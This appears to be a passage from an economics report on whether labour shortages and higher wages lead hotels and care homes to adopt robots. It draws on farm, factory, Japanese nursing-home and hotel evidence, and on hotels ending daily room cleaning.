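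Hotels today are more like the farms that grew strawberries, lettuce or asparagus, crops for which no comparable machine existed. Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) summarises an older thesis by Donald Wise on winter melons, another crop that people had to pick by hand. Wise estimated that production fell 23 percent and total employment 22 percent, while wages rose 67 percent and melon prices 6 percent. This wage rise is much larger than any Clemens and colleagues found, but they measured average farm pay across whole states, which could hide a steep rise in one small crop.

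The tomato harvest also suggests that a labour shortage need not raise pay much. Once a machine can do the work, employers start buying it when the wage reaches the break-even point, which keeps the wage from rising much further. If a good housekeeping robot broke even at $24 an hour, few hotels would offer $30 to attract attendants. A hotel that bought robots expecting $30 wages could then find that other hotels' robots had kept wages down.

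Factories have responded to immigration in a similar way. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that Ethan Lewis, a co-author of the Bracero study, had earlier found that plants making equipment and metal products adopted more automation in American cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants in the 1980s. Hémous and colleagues calculate from his figures that a 1 percent rise in the pay of less-skilled workers relative to others led to about 3.6 percent more automation, though they caution that this estimate relies on several assumptions.

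### Minimum wages and robot purchases

A minimum wage makes labour more expensive without making workers scarcer, so it helps isolate the effect of cost. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, studied American manufacturers between 1992 and 2021, using customs records to see when each firm first imported an industrial robot. The data covered about 240,000 firms, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Top AI economist who found 'significant and disproportionate impact' on entry-level jobs*.

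States with high minimum wages differ from others in many ways, so the researchers compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. These firms share a local economy but follow different wage laws. A 10 percent higher minimum wage was associated with an 8.4 percent higher rate of robot adoption.

That percentage is relative to the average rate of adoption, so the absolute effect is small. If 100 firms in every 10,000 would have bought a robot anyway, a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage would bring the number to about 108, and most firms would carry on as before.

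Lichtenberg also describes studies from other countries. In China, a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage made firms more likely to adopt robots between 2008 and 2012, especially highly productive and private firms. When Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, plants where many people did simple, routine manual work were the most likely to respond with robots. Turkey's 33.5 percent minimum wage increase in 2016 had no significant effect on robot purchases across all manufacturers, but medium-sized and large firms bought more. Large firms can spread the cost of installing and programming a robot over more output, and large hotels would have the same advantage.

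Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People Versus Machines*, studied workers' jobs rather than employers' use of machines. In American data from 1980 to 2015, higher minimum wages reduced the share of automatable jobs held by low-skilled people and made those already in such jobs more likely to end up out of work or in a worse job. Older manufacturing workers were among the hardest hit. Lordan (2019), in *People versus machines in the UK*, found a modest effect in Britain that had grown in recent years. Both studies cover a wider range of work than the robot studies, but neither shows directly that employers bought machines, since they could also have cut jobs by moving production or closing.

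### From higher wages to new inventions

The end of the Bracero programme also led to a surge in invention. San counted American patents for harvesting and mowing technology between 1948 and 1985 and matched them to 16 crops by searching their text for crop names. The share of seasonal work that foreign workers had done ranged from 2 percent for tobacco to 55 percent for lettuce.

After 1964, inventors filed 3.3 percent more patents related to a crop for each extra percentage point of its workforce that had been foreign. For a crop with the average earlier rate of about four patents a year, a foreign share one standard deviation (about 16 points) higher meant nearly three more patents a year. The increase peaked after three or four years and lasted for at least fifteen. It was larger for technologies related to the most labour-intensive tasks, as one would expect if inventors were trying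 to save labour.

Some of these inventions came so quickly that they must have been nearly ready when the programme ended. A patent also doesn't mean that a working machine exists or that farmers want one. People still pick most American strawberries by hand six decades later. San also found that farm values fell in the counties that lost the most workers, so the new technology did not make up for the owners' losses.

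Hémous and colleagues tested the link between wages and invention across much of the world's machinery industry. Companies that make automation equipment often sell it in several countries. One German company might sell mostly to the United States and another mostly to France. If American factory wages rise, the first company has more reason than the second to invent labour-saving machines, even though both pay the same wages at home.

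The researchers used patents to work out where each of 3,236 companies did business, and followed their inventions from 1997 to 2011. When the wages of their customers' low-skilled workers rose by 1 percent, the companies filed 2 to 5 percent more automation patents about two years later. Their other machinery patents, such as those for saving energy, barely increased, so the companies were probably not just inventing more of everything because business was good.

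Germany's labour market reforms of 2003 to 2005 provide a test of whether cheaper labour discourages automation. Economists credit the reforms with increasing the supply of workers and reducing labour costs, particularly for low-skilled jobs. Foreign companies that depended more on German customers then filed fewer automation patents than other companies did.

Ageing seems to have a similar effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the difference in ageing between Germany and the United States raises robotics patents by 24 percent relative to other patents. Together, these studies give good reason to believe that high labour costs direct research towards machines that replace workers.

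### Would hotels respond in the same way?

Nearly all this evidence comes from factories and farms. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that research on the effects of robots still mostly concerns conventional industrial and logistics machines, not general-purpose humanoids. The employers who responded most strongly to higher wages could buy a machine that worked, such as the tomato harvester or a welding robot.

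Acemoglu and Restrepo have a simple way to represent the difference. They place an industry's production tasks on a scale from 0 to 1 and use θ for the point up to which machines can do them. The output of the task at point z is

A × l + m, if z is at or below θ

A × l, if z is above θ

Here l is the labour used for the task, m is the machines used, and A is how productive labour is compared with a machine. An employer can choose whichever of labour or machines is cheaper for a task below θ, so a higher wage can lead them to choose machines. The wage doesn't affect machine purchases for a task above θ, because no machine is available to do it.

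Vacuuming a guest room's open floor is below θ, while scrubbing the toilet without a remote operator is above it. Vacuuming took less than a tenth of the cleaning time in the Seville hotel, so hotels could automate only a small part of the job with the machines now on sale, however high wages rise. The high minimum wage for hotel workers in Los Angeles may soon provide evidence of this. Comparing hotels in the city with those just outside it, as in the comparison across state borders, would probably show more robot vacuums in the city but no robot housekeepers.

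Higher wages can still encourage a company to try to raise θ. Suppose it costs $200 million to develop a housekeeping robot, and a successful one would earn its maker $1 billion. The project is worth trying if the chance of success is above 20 percent. If higher hotel wages increase those earnings to $1.2 billion, the chance only has to be above about 17 percent. The wage rise would make the project worthwhile for a company that put its chances at 18 percent, but not for one that put them at 5 percent.

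In this example, AI progress that raised the chance of success from 5 to 25 percent would have a far larger effect than the wage increase. Similarly, in the formal model, ageing leads to more invention in industries where automation is easier to develop. Housekeeping was not one of those industries for most of the past half-century. Programs that learn from recordings of people have made this work easier to automate, so wages may influence research on housekeeping robots more in the next decade than they did in the past.

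The patent results may not apply to hotel cleaning, because Hémous and colleagues measured the effect in established machinery industries, which had plenty of inventors and existing designs to improve. If the results did apply, the 14 percent real rise in American maids' pay between 2019 and 2025 would lead inventors to file roughly 30 to 90 percent more patents. That would mean 30 to 90 extra patents in a field that started with 100, but at most one extra in a field that started with one.

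Many of the companies now working on robots to clean bedrooms are responding to how much households would pay to avoid the work, rather than to hotel wages. Figure and 1X, for example, are developing robots for homes, where most people do their own cleaning unpaid. Hotels could benefit from this research despite having done little to prompt it.

Wages may still matter, because Sartor and colleagues find that the lowest-paid occupations are more exposed to robots than the highest-paid. On their exposure index, the lowest-paid group averages 0.23 and the highest-paid −0.65. If low pay has been holding back automation in some low-paid jobs, higher pay could lead employers to automate them. However, the index is only an upper bound, so it cannot show how many jobs this applies to.

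Hospitals are one part of the service sector where economists have seen employers respond to higher labour costs. Daron Acemoglu and Amy Finkelstein studied a 1983 change in how Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, paid hospitals. The change made labour more expensive relative to equipment, and the most affected hospitals adopted more medical technology. This shows that service employers can react much as factories do. But hospitals could buy scanners and other equipment that already existed, and such equipment does not do manual work like washing patients or changing beds.

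Hotels and care homes also have concerns that matter less in a factory. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* lists liability, regulation, worker acceptance and the cost of reorganising the workplace among the influences on adoption. A service robot could break a guest's laptop or frighten a resident with dementia, which a factory robot in a fenced cell cannot do. Employers in these services may therefore need a larger saving before they buy a machine, even if it can do the work.

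### Japan's experience

A shortage of workers has not been enough to produce robot housekeepers, even in Japan, where they would be expected first. Japan's population has been ageing for decades, and the country has some of the world's leading robot makers. In 2017, Japan and Germany together made more than 80 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide. Yet people still clean Japan's hotel rooms and do most of the washing and dressing in its care homes.

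Japan's factories and hotels had to recruit from the same shrinking workforce and could buy from the same robot makers. Only the factories installed robots in large numbers, which suggests that the nature of the work mattered more than the supply of workers.

Other explanations are possible. Economists expect scarcity to encourage automation mainly by raising wages, and Japanese wages hardly rose in real terms between the mid-1990s and the early 2020s. More women and older people took jobs, which eased the pressure on employers, and government price controls helped keep pay low in the care sector. Japan is therefore a poor test of what a large rise in cleaners' wages would do, though it is a good test of the effects of ageing.

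Japanese factories bought robots because prices fell as well as because workers were scarce. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* describes research by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, who found that falling robot prices led industries to use more robots and also to employ more people, because they could produce more. A hotel that is already full can't expand in this way, since cheaper cleaning doesn't give it more rooms to sell.

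Japan's inventors responded to the shortage of carers with lifting robots, from RIBA to AIREC, but after nearly twenty years the most advanced of them has lifted only a child-sized mannequin. This is very slow compared with the harvesting patents, which peaked within four years of the end of the Bracero programme, and it shows how long it can take to turn research into a usable product when the task is hard.

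When such a product arrives, employers in places with enough workers may use it too. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that ageing countries export more automation technology, which the rest of the world then adopts. A Florida hotel that has no trouble hiring could one day buy a robot that exists because Japan or South Korea was short of carers. In their model, wages do not fall when a country's own ageing leads it to develop and adopt robots, but robots from abroad can reduce both wages and employment.

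## What happened where service robots were adopted?

Japanese nursing homes have been buying robots for a decade, though these are simpler than the machines that lift patients without help, which are still in the laboratory. Economists' studies of the staff in these homes are the best evidence so far on how service robots affect low-paid workers. Hotels have used robots for about as long, but there is much less research on the results.

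### The robots in Japan's nursing homes

Japan's economy ministry counts a machine as a robot if it can sense information, make a decision based on it and take a physical action in response. By that definition a bed pad that alerts staff when a resident gets up is a robot. Eggleston and colleagues give the share of homes that had each type in 2017:

| Type of robot | What it does | Share of homes |
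|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects when a resident leaves the bed, falls or needs help | 14.9% |
| Transfer aid | Helps a carer lift someone, often as a suit or frame the carer wears | 7.7% |
| Mobility | Helps residents walk, bathe or use the toilet | 5.3% |
| Communication | Talks to residents or comforts them | 2.8% |
| Any robot | | 26.0% |

Only 2.9 percent of homes had a robot that helped with bathing, and 0.5 percent had one for using the toilet. The studies therefore provide little evidence about machines that take over intimate care. They mostly cover the effects of giving carers electronic monitoring and some help with lifting.

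### Using subsidies to find the effect

Eggleston and colleagues analysed 857 homes that answered a national survey in 2017. Homes with robots had more staff (an average of 87 against 78), but they were also more likely to have a human resources manager (68 percent against 58) and to be raising pay to keep staff (59 percent against 45). A well-run home might buy robots and also find it easier to recruit, even if the robots had no effect on staffing.

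The researchers got around this by using differences in robot subsidies between regions. In 2015 the central government began giving money to Japan's 47 prefectures, or regional governments, to improve long-term care. Some prefectures started spending part of it on robot subsidies earlier than others. In 2017 the number of robots they planned to subsidise ranged from none to 1.16 per nursing home, averaging 0.21. Prefectures subsidised the homes that applied on a first-come, first-served basis.

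Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, so the subsidies worked a little like a lottery that made robots cheaper for some homes. Economists call such an outside influence an instrumental variable. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect of adopting robots = difference in staffing ÷ difference in adoption

where both differences are between areas with large and small subsidies. Suppose 36 percent of homes have robots in a generous prefecture and 26 percent in a less generous one, and staffing is 2.6 percent higher in the first. If the subsidy affected staffing only through the extra 10 percent of homes that bought robots, adoption must have raised staffing in those homes by about 26 percent.

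The subsidies increased robot adoption. Each additional robot per home that a prefecture planned to subsidise raised the chance that a home had a robot by about 43 percentage points. A prefecture with the average plan would therefore have had an adoption rate about 9 percentage points higher than one with no plan.

The method fails if the subsidies coincided with something else that affected staffing. Eggleston and colleagues therefore adjusted for separate government funds for recruiting carers and improving buildings, along with local wages, unemployment and projected ageing. They couldn't repeat the analysis for 2018 because subsidies had spread so quickly that prefectures no longer differed enough. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures offered them.

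### More staff, on flexible contracts

The table compares the subsidy method's estimates with those from an ordinary comparison, which adjusts for the homes' other characteristics but not for hidden differences between them.

| Staff | Ordinary comparison | Subsidy method |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | +6% | +26% |
| Care workers | +4% | +28% |
| Nurses | +7% | +39% |
| Care workers on regular contracts | +3% | −8% |
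| Care workers on non-regular contracts | +8% | +106% |

Regular employees have contracts with no fixed end date and usually work full time for a monthly salary. Non-regular employees are often part-time or temporary and get fewer benefits. All of the growth came from non-regular staff. The estimated 8 percent fall in regular care workers is too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

The estimates based on subsidies are several times larger than those from ordinary comparisons. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes buy more robots where carers are scarce, which makes the robots look less useful in an ordinary comparison. Their explanation is plausible, but an effect this large from a few bed sensors is surprising. The estimate for all employees is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 5 to 46 percent.

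Much of the increase may reflect shorter hours, because the survey counted workers but not their hours. If a home replaces one full-time carer with two half-time carers, its headcount rises but the total hours of care stay the same. Eggleston and colleagues accept that there may be no overall effect on total hours.

The homes' finances also suggest that average hours per worker fell. Adoption had no significant effect on revenue growth, which is unsurprising because the state sets prices and nearly every bed is full. A home in that position could hardly pay for a quarter more staff working the same hours as before.

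Staff also seemed to become easier to keep. About a third of all homes reported problems with retention, and the subsidy method suggests that adopting robots reduced the chance of reporting them by about 26 percentage points. This estimate is very uncertain too, and it measures managers' perceptions. The estimated effect on actual turnover was also a reduction, but it was not statistically significant.

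The managers' answers fit what users say about the machines. In a survey of more than 700 managers in January 2020, 86 percent agreed that wearable lifting robots reduced workers' physical burden, and 72 percent agreed that monitoring robots relieved mental stress. Workers were less enthusiastic in a government survey of carers who had used monitoring robots, in which 42 percent said the robots reduced psychological burden and 32 percent said they visited residents' rooms less often.

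### What happened to pay

In the 2021 version of the study, Eggleston and colleagues also estimated the effect on wages, which is not in the main results of the 2026 version. They found that robots reduced the monthly pay of regular nurses by about 22 percent. The estimated fall in care workers' pay, 3 to 6 percent, was not statistically significant. Many care workers earned little more than the minimum wage, so their pay had little room to fall.

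Nurses' pay fell by 22 percent, and the researchers suspected that this was because the nurses worked fewer night shifts. Night work pays extra, and monitoring robots replace some of the rounds that staff make at night. Some nurses may also have moved to part-time hours. Without data on hours, nobody can tell whether the nurses worked less or were paid less for much the same work.

The 2021 version also found that wages fell by 7.7 percentage points as a share of revenue. If a home's wage bill fell from 60 percent of revenue to about 52 percent while revenue stayed the same and the number of employees rose by 26 percent, average pay per employee would fall by about 30 percent. That could happen if many new staff worked short hours, but it would be hard to reconcile with a large increase in full-time jobs.

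The results have also changed between versions. An undated event page from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI research, describes what seems to be an earlier analysis using the same subsidies. That analysis found little effect on overall staffing or wages, and an increase in turnover among regular care workers. Researchers often revise early estimates as their data improve, but a change this large is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures. The shift towards non-regular work appears in every version.

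### Following the same homes over time

Three of the same researchers later ran their own surveys, in early 2020 and 2022. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) analyses the results, which the journal *Labour Economics* published in 2025. According to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee*, 265 homes answered both surveys.

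The link between robots and jobs was much smaller than in the subsidy study. The researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, reports that having 10 percent more robots was associated with having 0.24 percent more employees and about 0.3 percent more caregivers. In a home with 80 employees, 0.24 percent is about one-fifth of a job. The average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 1.2 more caregivers or nurses.

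The two results aren't directly comparable, because one is about getting a first robot and the other is about having more of them. The first few bed sensors could make far more difference than the next few. Even so, the smaller estimate is a more believable guide to what happens when a home adds robots.

Researchers in the second study also asked how much robots did of three kinds of task: communicating with residents, helping them move around, and transferring them, for example from bed to wheelchair. The national survey had not covered this. When homes adopted a type of robot, robots did a larger share of the corresponding task, and caregivers spent more of their effort on what Lee and colleagues call "human touch" tasks.

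Care homes where robots did more of these tasks employed more caregivers, especially on non-regular contracts, so the robots did not seem to be simply replacing people. Fewer employees left as homes adopted robots, which would explain part of the increase.

Robot adoption in nursing homes was associated with more demand for part-time, less experienced staff and less demand for experienced staff, according to The Robot Report's *Robots in nursing homes can improve patient care, employee retention, finds study* (2025). One possible reason is that sensors give newcomers some of the information experienced carers already have, such as which residents are likely to get up at night. *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity revenue* (2024), a summary by the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports a 3 percent decrease in full-time care workers.

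### Restraints, bed sores and falls

Lee and colleagues also found that residents of homes with more robots were restrained less and had fewer pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by lying too long in one position. ITIF puts the reduction at 26 percent for pressure ulcers and 7 percent for night-time falls. Monitoring robots were the most strongly linked to better care.

A bed sensor could plausibly reduce the use of restraints. Staff may restrain a confused resident because they fear she will get up and fall, but they have less reason to if an alarm brings someone to her room in time. The sensor could help with pressure sores less directly, by sparing carers unnecessary rounds and leaving them more time to turn residents in bed.

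Extra staff could also explain part of the improvement. *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality*, which draws on surveys of more than 1,000 Japanese homes, finds fewer ulcers in homes with more full-time equivalent staff per resident, but no link between staffing and restraint use. The fall in restraint use is therefore better evidence of the robots' own effect than the fall in ulcers.

Some robots may have made care less safe. The Cato Institute summary reports more falls in homes with more mobility robots, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more by themselves. This is consistent with the reduction in night-time falls, since bed sensors and walking aids affect different risks. A home would need to count both kinds of fall to know whether its robots had made residents safer.

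These results are all associations. A new manager might buy sensors, improve the rota and retrain staff in the same year, and the pandemic disrupted homes between the two surveys. The researchers adjusted for size, management and local conditions, including COVID, but had no outside influence like the subsidies to separate the robots' effect from everything else.

### Why the homes kept their staff

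The simplest explanation is that the robots could not do a carer's job. A sensor can alert staff that a resident has got up, but a person still has to go and help. In a government trial in 40 homes, one employee could sometimes respond to an alert that had previously needed several, but the time required did not fall. Carers in the trial said that non-wearable lifting robots took time to use, but made transfers safer and gave them more chance to talk to residents.

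The legal minimum for staffing did not stop the average custodial home from cutting some staff. The law requires one carer or nurse for every three residents, but the average home had one for every 1.2. By headcount, a home with 60 residents needed 20 carers and nurses and had 50. It could not have dismissed 30 of them, because many worked part-time and the staff had to cover nights and weekends.

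The staff shortage probably mattered more. If machines save the work of one carer in a home that is short of three, the home is still short of two and has no reason to dismiss anybody. All the homes were also non-profits, which cannot pay out savings to shareholders. A commercial operator with enough staff might have used the same machines to cut shifts.

More jobs at the homes with robots also need not mean more carers in Japan. If robots make one home a better place to work, it may recruit carers from a nearby home and worsen that home's shortage. Robots would ease the national shortage only if they led people to stay in care work or enter it, or allowed the same number of carers to look after more residents. The lower quit rates are encouraging, but neither study followed employees after they left.

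Lechevalier (2022), an economist who studies Japan, argued in *Le Monde* that care robots make working conditions worse even where they improve care. James Wright's fieldwork also found that robots created extra chores, but he studied robots such as lifting machines. The benefits in the surveys came mainly from sensors, which need much less attention. These findings can all be true if a robot's effect on working conditions depends on how much attention it needs.

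### Japan's robot hotel

The best-known attempt to run a hotel with robots was also in Japan. The Henn na Hotel opened beside a theme park near Nagasaki in July 2015. Robot dinosaurs checked guests in, machines carried luggage, and a talking doll in each room answered questions. The company's founder, Hideo Sawada, wanted robots to run most of the hotel, but acknowledged at the opening that they couldn't make beds.

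In January 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the hotel had removed more than half of its 243 robots. One guest's doll kept waking him because it registered his snoring as a request. The luggage carriers could reach only about two dozen of the hotel's more than 100 rooms, and rain or snow could stop them. The dinosaurs could not photocopy passports, so employees had to do it. Employees had to deal with the robots' failures as well as the guests, so removing many of the machines reduced their workload.

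The brand survived and opened more hotels in Japan and abroad, with robots or on-screen characters at reception. The robots that lasted were largely an attraction, since a robot dinosaur at the front desk can bring in guests even if it saves no labour.

Some of the original failures would be easy to avoid now. Current language software can tell a question from a snore far more reliably and could answer most of what guests ask. But it cannot change the sheets, and people did the housekeeping even when the hotel had the most robots.

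### Vacuums and delivery robots

Hotels elsewhere have mostly bought robots for narrower jobs. A hotel on Long Island, New York, bought two robot vacuums for about $30,000 each. On the loan terms used earlier, the pair would cost about $23,300 a year before upkeep. At the median maid's wage plus 30 percent for other employment costs, the robots would have to free up about 1,050 paid hours a year to cover that cost, or nearly an hour and a half per machine per day.

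A large hotel with long corridors can achieve that if it actually schedules fewer staff hours. The robot's log can't show whether it did, because the log records only how long the robot ran.

Delivery robots save staff trips to guest rooms. In 2014 an Aloft hotel in Cupertino, California, began using a robot about the height of a child to take towels and toiletries to guests. An employee puts the item in a compartment and enters the room number. The robot calls the lift by radio, travels to the room and alerts the guest, who takes the item out.

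If such a robot makes 20 deliveries a day and each one spares an employee a six-minute trip, it saves two hours of work a day, worth about $44 on the same assumptions. But those two hours are spread over the day and night in six-minute pieces. A hotel with one receptionist on duty at two in the morning still needs her when the robot takes towels upstairs, though she is more productive because she can stay at the desk.

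These calculations do not measure what happened to staff. A good hotel study would record paid hours per occupied room before and after robots arrived and compare them with hours at similar hotels without robots. It would also count the time employees spent emptying and charging the robots and freeing them when they got stuck.

### If a robot could finish the room

Robots have mostly complemented workers in hotels and nursing homes because they do small parts of jobs that people still have to complete. A robot that could clean a whole guest room would be more of a substitute. The table shows how much human work 100 rooms would need if an attendant takes half an hour per room. The last two rows use the imaginary robot from the break-even calculations, which cleans one room an hour and leaves a fifth of its rooms for an attendant to redo.

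| Equipment | Hours of human work for 100 rooms |
|---|---|
| No robots | 50 |
| Robots that do all the bedroom vacuuming | 47 |
| Whole-room robots, one supervisor for every five | 30 |
| Whole-room robots, one supervisor for every 20 | 15 |

A hotel that needs 50 hours of work but can find staff for only 40 would still be short-staffed with the vacuums. Nobody would lose a job, and the attendants would be a little less rushed. The first version of the whole-room robot would reduce the staff hours needed to 30, covering the 10 unfilled hours and replacing a quarter of the existing work.

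The hotel might not have to dismiss anyone. If it stopped replacing people who left, its staff would shrink by a quarter within six months at the accommodation and food sector's turnover rate of about 5 percent a month. But people looking for cleaning work would find fewer openings.

Cheaper cleaning could create some extra work, for example if hotels that stopped cleaning occupied rooms every day started again. But each room would need only 18 minutes of a person's time, so the hotel would have to clean about a third more rooms than before to keep all 40 hours of human work. With one supervisor for every 20 robots, it would have to clean more than two and a half times as many rooms as before, which it can't do with the rooms it has.

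In manufacturing, robots can affect a single business differently from the industry as a whole. Eggleston and colleagues note that manufacturers that adopt robots generally have higher output and employment than those that don't, but a smaller share of their output goes to labour. Yet Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages across American local labour markets. Adopters may take business from competitors, which then cut jobs. Similarly, a hotel that used robots to lower its prices could fill more rooms and keep its attendants, while competing hotels lost guests and needed fewer attendants.

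## What else can employers do about a shortage?

A hotel that can't fill its housekeeping jobs has cheaper options than waiting for a robot that can clean a whole room. The simplest is to clean fewer rooms, which American hotels have done on a large scale since 2020.

### Cleaning less often

Before the pandemic, some hotels offered guests a drink or loyalty points for skipping a day's cleaning. Many reduced cleaning much further in 2020 as a health measure, then found that this saved money. In July 2021 Hilton said its non-luxury American hotels would clean rooms daily during a guest's stay only on request, according to CoStar News' *Opt-In Housekeeping Model Offers Staff Flexibility, Guest Choice* (2021). Daily cleaning has since returned at expensive hotels. Ivanova (2023), in *The hotel industry's comeback from the dead is being threatened*, reports that Hilton was restoring it at its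 luxury, full-service and lifestyle hotels. Marriott's premium brands cleaned daily and its cheaper ones every other day, according to Hotel Investment Today's *The housekeeping conundrum*.

Dropping daily cleaning saves more labour the longer guests stay. On the Seville timings, a three-night stay with daily cleaning takes 50 minutes of work, made up of two 15-minute stay-over cleans and a 20-minute check-out clean. Without the stay-over cleans it takes 20 minutes, or 27 if the check-out clean takes a third longer because the room wasn't cleaned during the stay. The hotel saves roughly half the work or more on a three-night stay, but nothing on a one-night stay.

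UNITE HERE, the main North American hotel workers' union, calculated in *Playing Dirty* that ending daily cleaning would eliminate up to 180,917 American hotel housekeeping jobs, or 39 percent of the total. An asset manager quoted in eTurboNews' *Is daily housekeeping in hotels really dead?* put the saving in housekeeping hours at only 14 percent. The union estimated the largest possible loss if every hotel ended daily cleaning, whereas many hotels still clean on request or every second day.

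Russo and Bell, in *Hoteliers Face a Decision on the Frequency of Housekeeping Post-Pandemic*, estimate that a 120-room hotel, three-quarters full at $120 a night, would save $63,000 to $82,000 a year by not cleaning rooms during guests' stays. That is about $2 to $2.50 per occupied room per night, including savings on laundry and supplies. If staff emptied bins, straightened beds and replaced towels on two days out of three and cleaned fully on the third, the gain in profit margin would be only about a quarter as large. Ivanova quotes a financial analyst's higher estimate of $110,000 for a 100-room hotel that pays $10 an hour and cleans every third day. To save that much, the hotel would have to cut 11,000 hours of work, which would require it to be full, with hardly any departures and 27 minutes saved on each skipped clean. Russo and Bell's estimate is therefore more believable.

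Fortune (2023) reports that Hilton had 8 percent fewer employees across its hotels than in 2019 but 14 percent more rooms, which works out to about 19 percent fewer employees per room. Less frequent cleaning can explain only part of that drop.

When hotels clean occupied rooms less often, check-outs make up a larger share of attendants' work. In Seville, a quota of 19 check-outs would take about 40 minutes longer than 19 mixed rooms, not counting the extra dirt. In a 2018 union survey at a Boston hotel, 92 percent of the 60 housekeepers who answered said that rooms without daily cleaning were harder to clean at check-out. Some housekeepers have also lost hours and income, according to Fortune (2024). Harder work and fewer hours may make recruiting even more difficult. The asset manager quoted by eTurboNews expected that the higher wages hotels were paying to attract housekeepers would cancel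 out the savings from less frequent cleaning.

Hotels argue that many guests don't want a daily clean. At MGM Resorts, more than 40 percent of guests declined it or hung up a "do not disturb" sign, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *More at stake than fresh towels* (2023). But in a 2020 McKinsey poll cited by UNITE HERE, fewer than 10 percent of American customers preferred to avoid daily cleaning. Both figures could be right, because a guest who declines cleaning one day may still want it the next. One frequent traveller told Ivanova that he books two one-night stays instead of one two-night stay, so that the hotel has to give him a clean room each day.

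Businesses are also limited in how much cleaning they can pass on to guests. Airbnb hosts often leave lists of chores, but since 20 November the company has restricted demands that guests wash dishes, strip beds or take out rubbish (Yamat, 2026, *Airbnb bans excessive checkout chores starting Nov. 20*).

Skipping a 15-minute clean of a stay-over room saves about $5.50 in labour at the median wage plus the usual 30 percent, with no machine to buy. It also weakens the case for robots, because a robot could clean those rooms in the morning before most guests check out. Without them, the robot would be left with the dirtiest rooms. If its day also shrank from five hours to four, the example robot's break-even wage would rise from $36 to $42.

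### Laws and contracts that restored daily cleaning

Since 2020, San Francisco has required hotels to clean occupied rooms daily unless the guest refuses. On 17 November 2026 the city's supervisors voted 9–2 to extend the rule indefinitely, with a final vote and the mayor's decision still to come, according to Focal News' *San Francisco Supervisors Advance Hotel Cleaning Mandate, Granting Union Right to Sue* (2026). The new version would let workers and their union sue hotels, with penalties of up to $5,000 per room per day. The maximum penalty for one room for one day would equal the labour savings from about 900 skipped cleans.

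Before the original law passed, opponents circulated an estimate that it would cost a 250-room hotel $220,000 a year, according to Hospitality Net's *Study*. The estimate came from Hotel Asset Value Enhancement, the consultancy whose hotels Russo and Bell analysed. It also covers the law's other cleaning requirements, so it overstates the cost of cleaning rooms daily.

Nevada adopted a similar rule in 2020 and repealed it in 2023. Hotels argued that the health reason for it no longer applied, that guests wanted a choice and that attendants were hard to find. The head of the Nevada Resort Association told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that most hotels had dozens of openings for attendants. The Culinary Union, UNITE HERE's Las Vegas branch, called the repeal a way to cut costs. It then won daily cleaning back in five-year contracts with more than 50 resorts, according to The Nevada Independent's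 *Governor dashes hopes for a daily room cleaning mandate* (2025). Those contracts bind the resorts until 2028, even though the governor promised in 2025 to veto a new law.

Washington, D.C., took a weaker approach. The Council's *Hotel Enhanced Cleaning and Notice of Service Disruption Temporary Amendment Act* (2024) let the mayor set cleaning rules but did not itself require daily cleaning, and it was due to expire after 225 days.

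A hotel under one of these rules needs more hours of cleaning than one that can skip days. If it can't find the staff, a robot becomes more attractive. A union that wins daily cleaning therefore protects jobs now but also enlarges the market for machines that could replace housekeepers.

### Better pay and longer hours

Economists have better evidence on pay and turnover in restaurants and nursing homes than in hotels. Arindrajit Dube, William Lester and Michael Reich compared neighbouring American counties with different minimum wages and found that a 10 percent higher minimum reduced turnover among restaurant workers by roughly 2 percent. A single hotel that raised pay should see a larger effect, because its wages would rise relative to its rivals'.

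Krista Ruffini found that higher minimum wages helped American nursing homes keep low-paid staff. Inspectors also recorded fewer violations, and fewer residents died. The homes stayed profitable by raising their prices and attracting residents who could pay more. State price controls prevent Japanese homes from raising their prices in this way.

Lower turnover alone rarely pays for a raise. A hotel that gave 15 attendants, each working 30 hours a week, another $2 an hour would spend an extra $46,800 a year. At the sector's usual turnover, it would replace about nine attendants a year. If each replacement cost $3,000 in advertising, training and slower work by new hires, turnover would cost $27,000 a year. Even if the raise stopped all turnover, the hotel would recover little more than half of what it spent. The rest would have to come from filling vacancies and selling rooms that would otherwise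 stay dirty.

Longer hours can cost much less. Fifteen attendants who work 36 hours a week do as much as 18 who work 30, so a hotel with three vacancies could fill the gap by offering its existing staff six more hours each. Some attendants would welcome the income, but others need short shifts because of children or a second job. Much of the work also has to be done between check-out and check-in, so extra hours later in the day don't help with it. In the United States, larger employers also have a reason to keep hours below 30 a week, since they may face a penalty if they don't offer health insurance to people who work 30 or more.

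Some hotels have agreed to far larger raises. The southern Californian branch of UNITE HERE won contracts in 2024 that will pay room attendants at most of the covered hotels $35 an hour by July 2027, according to Jobs & Hire's *Hospitality Workers Reached 98% Vote, Ratifying New Contract's Increased Pay* (2024). That is about twice the national median and should make vacancies much easier to fill. It is also within about a dollar of the example robot's break-even wage, so these hotels would be among the first to gain from a working robot.

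### Hiring from abroad

Japan's working-age population will shrink by nearly 15 million over the next two decades, according to projections cited by Gioino (2026). In 2019 the government created a Specified Skilled Worker visa for industries short of staff, including nursing care and hotels. Applicants for care jobs must pass tests in care skills and Japanese, and employers must pay them at least as much as Japanese staff doing the same work. The basic visa lasts up to five years and does not allow workers to bring their families. Carers who pass Japan's national care examination can move to another visa and stay.

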